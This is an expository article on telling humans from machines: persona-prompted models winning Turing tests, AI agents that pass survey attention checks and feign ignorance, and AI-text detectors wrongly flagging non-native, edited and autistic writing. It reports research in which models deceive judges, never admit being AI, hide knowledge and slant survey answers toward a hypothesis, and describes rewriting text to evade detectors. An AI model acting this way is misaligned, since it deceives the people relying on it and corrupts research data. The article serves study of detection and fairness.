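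The judges' most common reasons also differed from those behind their most accurate verdicts. They most often cited linguistic style (27%), including typing errors, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Many reported only a gut feeling. Judges were most accurate when they cited how a partner handled questions, such as always asking one back, or the partner's lack of knowledge. One judge who recognised the human explained, "They didn't know something that any AI should know."

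If machines usually show what they know, a judge can reasonably treat ignorance as a sign of humanity. But the judge will then also treat knowledge as a sign of a machine, which puts experts at a disadvantage. The judges who mistook Cynthia Clay, a Shakespeare enthusiast, for a program in 1991 overestimated the programs of the day, but a judge in 2025 would be right to think that a language model could talk at length about *Hamlet*.

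A persona can make expert knowledge a less reliable sign of a machine. Suppose a judge believes that 2% of people and 90% of machines can answer some obscure question. If the partner is equally likely to be either, a right answer leaves about a 2% chance that the partner is human. Now suppose the machine is playing a teenager and gives the right answer only 3% of the time. The chance that a partner who answers correctly is human is then 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. The right answer is now weak evidence, but a judge who still uses the old figures will treat it as nearly conclusive. The machine will usually avoid suspicion by saying that it doesn't know, while a person who answers correctly will still be taken for a machine.

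Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts as confederates, so their study cannot show how often experts are mistaken for machines. They also combined the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts across all the machines, including those that had no persona and no instruction to hide their knowledge. Treating too much knowledge as a sign of a machine may have worked mostly against those machines.

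Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted judges' accuracy across the two groups. The students did better than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask one another about campus life and current slang, but most of them still chose GPT-4.5 over the real person.

### Judging from the transcript alone

People online often read conversations they took no part in. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, 2024) tested how well such readers can tell humans from machines. They took 500 transcripts from an earlier two-party test, half with a human partner and half with a machine, and had 109 students read 50 each. The students were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the judges who had held the conversations.

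Each transcript had a single hidden partner, so people mistaken for machines and machines mistaken for people can be counted separately. Readers called the real people human 58% of the time, a false-positive rate of 42%. They called the most successful GPT-4 version human 78% of the time, though the original judges had been almost evenly split on it in the sample. Readers still recognised ELIZA in 85% of cases, so they were paying some attention.

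Part of the drop is probably because readers cannot ask follow-up questions or notice how long a reply took. But the groups may also have differed in other ways, since the readers were students and the original judges had come through social media. Accuracy was also lower on longer transcripts. The original judges could stop early, and they may have done so once a partner had revealed what it was, which would leave the clearest evidence in the shortest chats.

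The readers improved over their 50 transcripts although nobody told them whether they were right. Many said they first looked for formal or correct writing and later became suspicious of too much slang. That suspicion would help against a machine with a slangy persona, but it would also count against real teenagers who write that way.

Rathi and colleagues gave the same transcripts to GPT-4, which, like the human judges, rated the best GPT-4 version as human more often than the real people, and by a wider margin. It called the real people human only 35% of the time and the best GPT-4 version 71% of the time.

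### Tests with other results

Judges have also identified language models easily. Sharon Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit on their three-party game with GPT-4 Turbo, and all but one participant identified the machine. Rahimov and colleagues put the success rate at 97% and attribute this to the longer conversations. They also describe a test by Restrepo Echavarría in which judges asked questions over WhatsApp for about seven minutes and recognised ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten.

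Time alone is unlikely to explain the difference. For the journal version, Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games with 205 Prolific participants, who had to talk for a full 15 minutes. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona. Judges chose GPT-5 over the person in 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa in 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA in 16 of 95 (17%). GPT-5's lead over people was only just larger than chance would explain. Prolific judges had chosen LLaMa in 65% of the shorter games, so the extra minutes may have helped them a little, although a fall of that size could be chance. Even with three times as long, judges still could not pick out the human from GPT-5 or LLaMa. Temtsin and colleagues had used an older model as well as a different time limit, and either could have mattered.

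A Finnish test removed the time limit and used a newer model. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 judges put written questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2 in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers preregistered a prediction that the judges would do well, because models learn from much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the formal language. The prediction failed. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

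A success rate of 17 in 36 games is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 32% to 63%, so the judges' reasons are more informative than the result. In 23 of the 178 rounds of questioning, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human. They were right in two of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. One judge asked what advice the partners would give their ten-year-old selves, and chose as human the partner who left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form over the one who recommended buying Bitcoin at 18. Segersven and Henttonen attribute such errors to an outdated belief about what AI can write. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for known habits and limits of language models, or for signs of a personal life.

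In the American test, GPT-4.5 needed a persona that researchers had written and selected. Bergen said in the university's statement that models could appear human but might be less able to work out what that would take. The newer model in the Finnish test could evidently describe a suitable persona itself. When Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment and asked it to suggest a prompt, it proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who hesitates, forgets details and wants to seem ordinary rather than intelligent.

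The researchers added one instruction, telling the model to match the length of the human's answer. This removed a clue that can be useful. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people identified AI agents with high confidence, and the agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's. The Finnish judges might have done better without the length instruction.

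Speech was still harder to fake than text in 2025. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded conversations, most of them 20 to 60 seconds long, between volunteers and nine speech systems, and mixed them with conversations between people. They collected 2,968 judgments from 397 listeners through an online game. No system passed. Listeners judged the systems human in 7% to 31% of trials, depending on the system, and gave the right answer 73% of the time overall. The systems' regular rhythm, misplaced stress and lack of hesitation gave them away, as did agreeing with and thanking their partners too readily. The content of their speech was otherwise rarely a problem.

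Even so, listeners mistook about 30% of the real human conversations in the test set for machine ones, but only 16% of the conversations with speech systems for human ones. With H at 70% (human conversations called human) and F at 16% (machine conversations called human), the sensitivity d′ is about 1.5 and the criterion c is about +0.2, which means a slight leaning towards "machine". The researchers had removed many human recordings in which speakers interrupted each other, because the systems could not yet do this. The remaining speakers were unusually orderly, which may have made them sound more mechanical. Listeners who knew AI well did better than those least familiar with it (79% against 64%), unlike Jones and Bergen's judges. These listeners heard short recordings and could not question anyone, and the systems date from 2025.

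### Do such games measure the judges?

Rahimov and colleagues criticize the 2025 test because its chats contained few messages and judges earned no bonus for being right. They add that alternating between judging and being judged may have confused participants, and that a judge who had spotted one machine might expect the next to behave the same way. Accuracy did fall over the rounds. They take the judges' frequent failure to spot ELIZA as confirmation that the set-up was flawed. Judges did much better in the researchers' own side-by-side test, but that test used a very small model.

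These criticisms of the judges' effort are fair, but careless judging pushes results towards 50%, because a judge who isn't trying guesses at random. Carelessness can explain why ELIZA won 23% of its games instead of almost none, but not why GPT-4.5 won 73%, which requires judges who consistently preferred something about the machine.

The transcripts contained enough evidence to tell GPT-4.5 and LLaMa from people more often than the judges did. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) asked newer AI models to pick the conversation with a human partner in each of 557 pairs from the test. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% of pairs and GPT-5.5 in 76%, compared with 55% for the original judges on the same pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in wording, reached 89%. The newer models may have had an advantage from seeing the older ones'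 writing in training.

The persona also made the newer models worse at detecting machines. Opus 4.6 fell from 96% accuracy on machines without a persona to 59% on machines with one, and GPT-5.5 fell from 93% to 58%. The human judges fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero, which relies on word statistics, was about as accurate with the persona as without it, but its accuracy on ELIZA was only 59%. Both language models, which attend to what a partner says, caught ELIZA every time.

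The objection is therefore largely correct if someone offers the 73% as a measure of GPT-4.5's intelligence. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness, and expect its results to shift as people's expectations change. But the model's behaviour matters too, because the same kind of judges gave GPT-4.5 very different scores with and without its persona. Ordinary people in short chats are also a sensible group for studying who gets mistaken for what, since they make most such judgments, and anyone they wrongly took for a machine would still be affected.

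Judges might do better if they know the person being imitated. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game in which a language-model system imitated one researcher. They gave the system ten years of the researcher's private messages and asked 20 friends and colleagues to play. In ten rounds the system competed with a friend who was pretending to be the researcher, and judges chose the system in seven. In 20 rounds it competed with the actual researcher, and judges correctly chose the researcher in 13. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance.

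Wellyanto and colleagues published their results in November 2026. ChatGPT 5.2 is the newest model that judges questioned live in the tests against people in general, but the strongest models of late 2026 are newer.

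## AI respondents that pass as people in surveys and paid online tasks

Jones and Bergen recruited more than half of their participants through the website Prolific. Researchers who use such websites never meet the participants and pay them for each survey they finish, so some participants click at random and others have a program answer for them. Researchers build checks into their surveys to keep these answers out. The checks serve the same purpose as the judge in a Turing test, but without follow-up questions.

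### What the checks assume

The most common test is the attention check, an instruction hidden in a longer text. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, raters came across an order to ignore the question and choose 6, followed by a request that any language model reading it choose 1. The order catches careless people and crude programs if they don't read it, and the request catches a language model if it obeys.

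Trap questions ask about things that almost nobody has done, on the assumption that a bogus respondent will say yes without considering whether the answer is plausible. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes four such questions from the Pew Research Center's November 2024 online survey of 11,114 Americans. One asked about Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist, and another about service on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which only two were ever built.

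Open questions ask for a reply in the respondent's own words. According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, researchers expected to spot a machine's reply easily. Some surveys also record typing, on the assumption that a machine's text appears all at once or at an unnaturally fast and even pace.

### Westwood's survey-taker

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, set out to show that most of these assumptions no longer hold. Westwood built an AI agent around o4-mini, an OpenAI model. For each survey, the agent received a description of an invented American, including age, education, income and home state. It kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent. A general prompt told the agent to give plausible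 human answers but included no instructions for particular questions.

Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks from published research, 300 times each, with a new character every time. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and passed 18 of the 20 checks every time. It never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president. When asked to type 17 if it was human and the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) reports that three much smaller open models also passed all of their attention checks in every run.

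People do worse than AI respondents on comparable trap questions. In Mercer's survey, 18% of respondents said yes to at least one of the four. Trap questions can still identify careless people, but a correct answer is little evidence that the respondent is human.

The 99.8% covers only the agent's answers. To save time, Westwood generated the answers for these trials without the part of the program that fills in web pages, so the trials did not test whether the agent's typing would pass as human. He also had no human comparison group, and says the agent's answers need not match those of a real population.

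### When the right answer counts against you

Other checks expose machines by their ability to do things most people can't. Westwood calls these checks "reverse shibboleths", because a shibboleth is a word that exposes outsiders who can't pronounce it. His tasks included writing a program in the old programming language FORTRAN, translating into Mandarin, solving a calculus problem and quoting the US Constitution exactly.

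The agent declined 97.7% of these tasks, usually with a version of "don't know". It always declined the FORTRAN task, but it attempted the calculus in 11.7% of runs. Most of its attempts came when it was playing someone with a postgraduate degree. Turing had expected a machine to hide its skill at arithmetic in much the same way. This result is weaker than the one for attention checks, because Westwood had used questions of this kind to refine the prompt before finalizing it. It shows that a designer can get a model to hide its knowledge, but not how often a model would do so without that preparation.

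The agent also hid more of its knowledge when it played less educated characters. It named 95.5% of state capitals correctly when playing characters with a postgraduate degree and 30.0% when playing those who had not finished high school. Its overall score was 74.8%, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for the public.

The check flags respondents who complete the Mandarin translation, so it also flags people who know the language and have no reason to hide it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 respondents are agents, and that 2% of the 950 people complete the translation. If every agent also translates, the check flags 69 respondents, of whom 19 are people. If the agents decline 97.7% of the time, it flags about one agent and the same 19 people, so nearly everyone it removes is a person who knows Mandarin.

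Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, asked participants what shape a red ball is. About 80% of those suspected of using a language model called it a sphere or spherical, while most others wrote "round" or "circle". "Sphere" is the more exact answer, so a researcher who used this clue would also suspect people who answer precisely. The 46 suspected users were also much more likely to want dinner with a scientist, and six of them chose Alan Turing.

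Trap questions can also exclude honest respondents who have had unusual lives. Anyone who had served on one of the icebreakers and said so would have failed Mercer's check. They would have lost their say in the poll, though there are so few such people that excluding them would barely affect the results.

### How many answers come from models?

In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program trained to recognise machine-written text. They warned that summarising suits language models unusually well, so the figure may not apply to other tasks.

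Later estimates depend heavily on what researchers count. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. One answer included "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". People also copy words to look them up, so 45% is best read as an upper limit. Xu and Malkin counted only participants who pasted in a more suspicious pattern or admitted to using AI. In the summer of 2025 they flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

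Those studies were mainly about people who get help from a model. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for agents that complete the whole survey. They tried 12 tests on seven platforms and, unlike Westwood, also on 211 people who took the survey in person. They then kept the five tests that caught many commercial agents and hardly any of these people. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five:

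| Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| Verified people, in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk (through CloudResearch) | 41.0% |

The 2.4% are false positives, five people out of 211, and three of the five came from the reverse check. This rate matters more on Prolific than on Mechanical Turk. Twelve of the 200 Prolific respondents failed, and at that rate nearly five of them would be people. Only one or two of the 41 who failed on Mechanical Turk would be. The true numbers may be higher, because people at home look things up and paste text more freely than people with a research assistant beside them. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers at the end of July 2026.

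### What hidden machine answers do to a measurement

Researchers often measure an AI model against a human baseline, the average result of a group of people. Suppose that people really score 60% on some test and a model scores 90%, a gap of 30 points. If 30 of 100 online respondents secretly let the same model answer for them, the "human" average becomes 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 = 69%, and the gap shrinks to 21 points. In general,

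measured gap = (1 − p) × true gap

where p is the share of supposedly human answers that come from the model. If p were 41%, the gap would be just under 18 points. A researcher who knew p could undo the damage by dividing by 1 − p, but the estimates above show how uncertain p is.

The formula assumes that the hidden model performs as well as it can. An agent like Westwood's, which plays a character, would distort the baseline less predictably. For example, a study of how schooling affects knowledge of state capitals would partly measure what o4-mini produces when told to play a person with little schooling.

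Zhang and colleagues found a shift of this kind in real data when they asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among the verified people. Without the respondents who had failed the tests, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer reliably different from the verified average. The high ratings raised the average whether they came from agents or from people who cheat with AI, who probably also approve of it.

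Careless people add random noise, which tends to hide a real effect, whereas AI agents can exaggerate it. Westwood repeated an experiment on whether Americans are more willing to support a military strike on a country if it is not a democracy. The agent's answers showed an effect about 22 percentage points larger than the original study found in people. When asked, the agent also guessed the hypothesis in more than 84% of runs. Westwood concludes that the agent adapted its answers to what the researcher hoped to find, though the published result may have been in the model's training data.

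### Honest people whom the checks remove

Stricter checks for machines also remove real people. More than 16% of the verified people failed some of the tests that Zhang and colleagues discarded. Without verified people for comparison, a researcher could easily have taken those failures as evidence of many machine respondents.

Mercer compared three ways of removing bogus respondents, who include careless and dishonest people as well as programs. Trap questions flagged 18% of the sample, and a commercial screening service flagged nearly half. Both methods improved the data somewhat. Keeping only respondents whose names and addresses matched a list of registered voters removed 64% of the sample and made the data slightly worse.

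The reason was that the method treated refusal to give a name and address as a sign of fraud. About half the sample had refused, but most of them were probably genuine people who wanted privacy. Only 3% of them said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, a common sign of bogus answers, compared with 12% of those who agreed to identify themselves.

Mercer could not directly count the people who were wrongly removed, but there may have been many. The screening service failed about a third of all respondents on its own open question, whereas Pew's reviewers found fault with only 12% of the answers to theirs. This is weak evidence, because the questions differed and the standards may have too.

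Removing human experts by mistake also distorts a baseline. Suppose that a tenth of the people in the earlier example are experts who score 95%. If a check removes every machine but also removes these experts, the average of the remaining people falls from 60% to about 56%, and the gap to the model grows from 30 points to 34.

Westwood warns that harder checks may filter out people with less education and non-native speakers. Statistical methods can also flag real people whose answers are unusual. SSRS, an American survey firm, trains a program on the answers of a trusted sample and flags online respondents whose answers fit together less well than those of 99% of that sample. The rule would therefore flag about 1% of the trusted people too.

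Litman, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, traced many apparent bots to people abroad who know little English and fill in surveys for money. Calling them machines is a false positive, but a poll of Americans should still exclude them.

### The industry's replies and the remedies

Survey companies and their allies replied quickly. *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, an article in Research Live, called the threat "massively overstated". The most detailed objection came from Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) in *Reply to Westwood*, which the journal that had published Westwood's study rejected. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. They argue that completing a single survey is much easier than remaining on a well-run platform, where an agent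 would need a credible account and a long record free of suspicious patterns. Westwood did not test this, so the objection is sound. Their complaint that he withheld his code is only partly right, since his manuscript says he withheld only the scripts for submitting answers.

The tests by Zhang and colleagues partly support the industry. They caught all six agents that independent experts had built without seeing the survey. The most effective test was based on typing, which Westwood's main trials had left out, and it flagged none of the 211 verified people. But when a person helped one commercial agent through the survey, the five tests together missed a third of its attempts.

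The tests also never caught a seventh agent, whose designer knew all of them in advance. Zhang and colleagues are not very worried about it, because it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. But that loss would not deter someone who wants to change a poll. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. At $6.23 each, 52 would cost about $324, although the attacker would also need accounts that the pollster happened to select.

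Simpler remedies have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked one group on Prolific not to use AI, and the share they flagged fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group this could be chance. Rilla and colleagues cite a study in which up to 24% of workers used a language model after being asked not to. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce the use of models, but 29% of the answers were then useless, such as "traffic jam" in response to a question about data policy.

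Asking respondents whether they used AI works better on agents than on people. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin had three commercial agents attempt their survey. Google's agent refused every time, and the other two admitted to using AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. All 150 human participants on Prolific had denied using AI, including those the researchers had flagged. But Westwood's agent, which was instructed to pass as human, never admitted to being an AI, so the question probably catches only people who have not prepared their agents for it.

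Rilla and colleagues consider live video interviews the surest way to know that a person is answering. But these interviews take far more staff time. They also require participants to show their faces, and half of Mercer's respondents would not even give their names.

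## Detection software and the writing of non-native speakers and professional authors

Teachers with a hundred essays to mark cannot interview every student by video, and many instead use AI-text detectors, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers used one regularly. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for their assignments.

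Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a detector has only the finished text to judge, whereas the interrogator in Turing's test can always ask another question. The detector's result therefore depends on which features of the text it measures, and on whose writing its makers had in mind when they chose those features.

### How detectors work

The oldest method relies on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity combines the probabilities of the words that actually came next:

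perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln p(word | the words before it) ]

Here N is the number of words, and the sum runs over all of them. The same number comes from multiplying the N probabilities, taking the Nth root and dividing 1 by the result.

Suppose a text begins "We had a very" and continues with "good time", and the model gives each of those two words a probability of 1/4. The product of the probabilities is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the perplexity of the two words is the inverse, 4. This is the same perplexity as if each word were one of four equally likely options. If the writer replaces "good" with "riotous", the model might give that word a probability of only 1/2,500. If the probability of "time" stays at 1/4, the product is 1/10,000 and the perplexity is 100.

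Language models write by choosing words they assign a high probability, so their text tends to have low perplexity. A simple detector flags every text whose perplexity is below a cut-off.

Some detectors also measure variation between sentences, or "burstiness". Chambers and Kelley calculate it as the standard deviation of the sentence lengths divided by their average. Three sentences of 12 words each score zero, while sentences of 4, 12 and 20 words have the same average length but score about 0.54. GPTZero measures how much the predictability of the wording varies across the text, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tested it in 2026.

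Perplexity alone has a weakness, because an essay on an unusual subject will contain improbable words whoever wrote it. A likelihood ratio would deal with this by comparing how probable the text is if a machine wrote it with how probable it is if a person did. Nobody knows the second probability, so programmers use substitutes. The detector Binoculars compares the probabilities that two different language models give to the same words. Another, Fast-DetectGPT, checks whether the words are more probable than the alternatives a model might have put in their place.

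A trained classifier is a neural network that learns to sort texts into human and machine from examples of known origin, without such a formula. Pangram, a commercial detector, works this way. In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, an article on the company's website, Emi (2025) explains that the company reduces errors through hard-negative mining. It runs a trained version of the detector over huge collections of human writing and picks out the texts that most resemble machine writing. A language model then writes a matching text for each one, and the company trains the detector again on both. The training also penalises mistaking human text for machine text much more heavily than the reverse.

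A classifier learns whatever separates its human examples from its machine ones, which may have nothing to do with style. Emi recalls an early version of Pangram that did very well on one set of Wikipedia articles and badly on another. In the first set, a quirk of the data had garbled the phonetic spelling of names in the human articles, and the network had learned to detect the garbling.

All these methods produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be for a text to be labeled machine-written. A higher threshold falsely flags fewer people but misses more machine-written text.

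### Why plain writing looks machine-made

People who write in a second language usually know fewer of its words, so they rely on the common ones. Language models give common words the highest probabilities, so these writers' text has low perplexity. If the perplexity falls below a detector's cut-off, the detector labels the text as machine-written. The same can happen to a lab report written in standard phrases, or to the work of a careful writer who removes every eccentric word.

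A crude example shows why a better formula doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that a detector can tell only whether a text is plain or unusual, and that 90% of machine texts and 40% of human texts are plain. The best it can do is to call the plain ones machine-made. It then wrongs 40% of the people and misses 10% of the machines, an average error of 25%. Schnell gives the general rule for equal numbers of human and machine texts:

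smallest possible average error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) ranges from 0, when people and machines are equally likely to produce any given text, to 1, when no text could come from both. In the example it is 0.5, so a detector that looks only at plainness has an error rate of at least 25%. A detector that also measures something else might find less overlap.

If 80% of people writing in a second language write plainly, the same rule flags 80% of them, twice the rate for people in general, even though neither the machines nor the detector has changed. The detector's designer believed that most human writing is unusual, which was true only of the writers the designer had studied. Schnell therefore argues that human writing has no single distribution. A detector has to work for schoolchildren, lawyers and novelists, and good results with one group are weak evidence that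 it will work for the others.

Famous texts can also have low perplexity, because a model that has seen a text many times in training predicts it easily. Perhaps for this reason, Pangram's engineers test every new version of their software on the Declaration of Independence and do not release one that classifies it as machine-written.

### Ninety-one essays in 2023

The best-known evidence against detectors dates from March 2023, less than four months after the release of ChatGPT. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tested seven detectors, including GPTZero, Originality.ai and one by OpenAI, on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum. People had written the forum essays by 2020 for the TOEFL, an English examination for non-native speakers.

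On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays (61.3% according to Schnell) and 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had markedly lower perplexity than the rest.

Acting only when several detectors agree prevents fewer mistakes than a teacher might hope. If the seven detectors had made their errors independently, all of them would have flagged the same human-written essay in at most about three cases (0.612 to the seventh power is about 3%). They did so in six times as many, presumably because they relied on much the same clue. Turing's warning about multiplying factors that aren't independent applies here.

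The American children and the TOEFL candidates differed in age, task and much else, so the comparison between them is weak evidence about language. Liang and colleagues therefore also asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The essays' perplexity rose, and the average share flagged as AI-generated fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. Only one essay was still flagged by every detector.

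They also had ChatGPT simplify the American essays to read as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the share flagged rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. This result is harder to interpret because ChatGPT had rewritten the essays, so the detectors may have been responding to its involvement as well as to the simpler vocabulary. The TOEFL result doesn't have this problem, because ChatGPT's involvement should have raised the share flagged, but the share fell.

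The same technique also hid text written entirely by a machine from the detectors. They at first flagged up to 100% of 31 college admissions essays by ChatGPT, but at most 13% after the researchers asked ChatGPT to rewrite the essays in more literary language.

Liang and colleagues described their work as a pilot study and warned that most of the detectors used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to measure probabilities. Their result also does not mean that every detector must be unfair to non-native writers. In a later study described by Schnell, Jiang and colleagues built their own detectors for essays from the GRE, an American exam for graduate school admission. They separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and found no disadvantage for non-native writers, even though the detectors used perplexity as one of their measures. Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*,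 plausibly concludes that the bias shrinks when detectors are trained on enough writing by non-native speakers.

Researchers continue to report high false-positive rates. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review about medical students, reports a median rate of 55.7% for non-native writers in six experimental studies, compared with 3.2% for native writers. A university cannot infer from a median over several studies how the detector it has bought will perform.

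### What a human editor does to the score

Liang and colleagues used a machine to change the wording, while Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used human edits. They obtained 135,389 documents by non-native speakers from Wordvice, a company that edits academic English. Each document came in its original version and a version corrected by a native speaker. Both versions have the same author and content, so a detector that responded only to who wrote a text should give them about the same score.

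The researchers tried 13 publicly available detectors. For the false-positive rates they used documents from 2018 to 2022, which almost certainly contain no ChatGPT text. The rates ran from 0% to 100%:

| Detector | Method | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Word statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
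| Fast-DetectGPT | Comparison of probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Comparison of probabilities | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | Two language models | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same corrections thus led Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ to rate the documents as more likely to be machine-written and MAGE to rate them as less likely. MAGE's score fell further the more the editor had changed, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 in the most heavily edited fifth. The scores of six of the 13 detectors changed too little to matter in practice.

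Park and colleagues suggest that professional editing makes a text more predictable, and so more likely to be flagged by detectors that rely on word statistics. In Liang's experiment, using ChatGPT to improve the English had the opposite effect. The difference may be that ChatGPT was prompted to use richer words, whereas an editor mostly corrects grammar and replaces odd phrases with common ones. A non-native writer who pays for help cannot know in advance whether it will raise or lower the detector's score.

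The changes are better evidence than the rates themselves. Park and colleagues converted each detector's output to a common scale and flagged everything above 0.5, without adjusting the threshold for any detector. The detector based on average log-likelihood therefore flagged every text with a perplexity below about 148, if the logarithms are natural ones. Most competent English prose scores well below that, so it is unsurprising that this detector flagged 99.8% of the originals. Two of the paper's tables also give different rates for MAGE before editing, 16.7% and 21.9%, for what seems to be the same period.

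The low false-positive rates call for caution too, because the study included no machine-written texts. A detector that labeled every text human would also have a false-positive rate of zero.

Jeong works for Wordvice, which supplied the documents and has an interest in showing that its customers may face false accusations. The 13 detectors include none of the leading commercial ones, which many schools and publishers use.

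### Autistic writers

Some autistic people report that readers and detectors mistake their writing for a machine's. Chambers and Kelley collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums with similar personal stories. They ran the posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 text.

The detection software flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Short posts were more likely to be flagged, and those in the autism forums were shorter on average, so the researchers repeated the test on posts cut to exactly 300 words. The software still flagged more of the autism forum posts, 1.7% against 1.2%, a difference of five posts in a thousand.

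The autism posts had about the same perplexity as the others, or slightly higher, so low perplexity does not explain the gap. Chambers and Kelley could not verify who was autistic, and they used a single detector that was already obsolete. Some of the posts were recent enough for a language model to have written them. The study gives a reason to test current detectors on autistic writers, but it does not show how they would perform.

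The RoBERTa detector that flagged 93% of the academic manuscripts is a version of the OpenAI detector that flagged under 2% of the Reddit posts. The kind of writing may not fully explain the gap, because OpenAI released the detector in more than one size and the two teams prepared their texts differently. Still, a detector's false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of text it was tested on.

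### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words each. The passages came from 99 established authors, split equally between bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and all dated from before 2022. For each author, three AI models wrote a passage from a simple request, such as one for a short story about a lost dog. They also wrote one in imitation of the author, after seeing five samples. The table shows how often each detector was wrong:

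| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human passages flagged as AI** | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Human fiction only | 0 of 165 | 0 of 165 | 16 of 165 (10%) |
| **AI passages missed, simple request** | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (under 1%) |
| **AI passages missed, imitation** | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |

GPTZero and Originality.ai were both among the seven detectors Liang tested three years earlier. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero still relies on perplexity and burstiness, so these measures do not necessarily make a detector mistake human writing for AI text. Emi mentions that GPTZero now reports a false-positive rate of 1.1% on Liang's TOEFL essays, or one essay in 91, although it labels another 6.6% as possibly containing AI text.

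Most of Originality.ai's errors affected fiction writers. A 10% error rate would be alarming for them, since an author could lose a contract over a single flag.

A detector that wrongly flagged none of 495 passages could plausibly still have a true error rate as high as 0.6%. At that rate, it would get through 495 passages without a mistake about one time in 20 (0.994 to the power of 495 is about 5%). Dividing 3 by the number of passages gives roughly the same limit. The limit may be higher, because each author supplied five passages. If a detector's mistakes depend mainly on the author's style, the test resembles one with 99 independent cases, and the limit is nearer 3%.

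The writers were also well known, and their work was freely available online, so detector companies may have trained on some of it as examples of human writing. Results for published essayists are also weak evidence of how detectors treat students writing in a second language.

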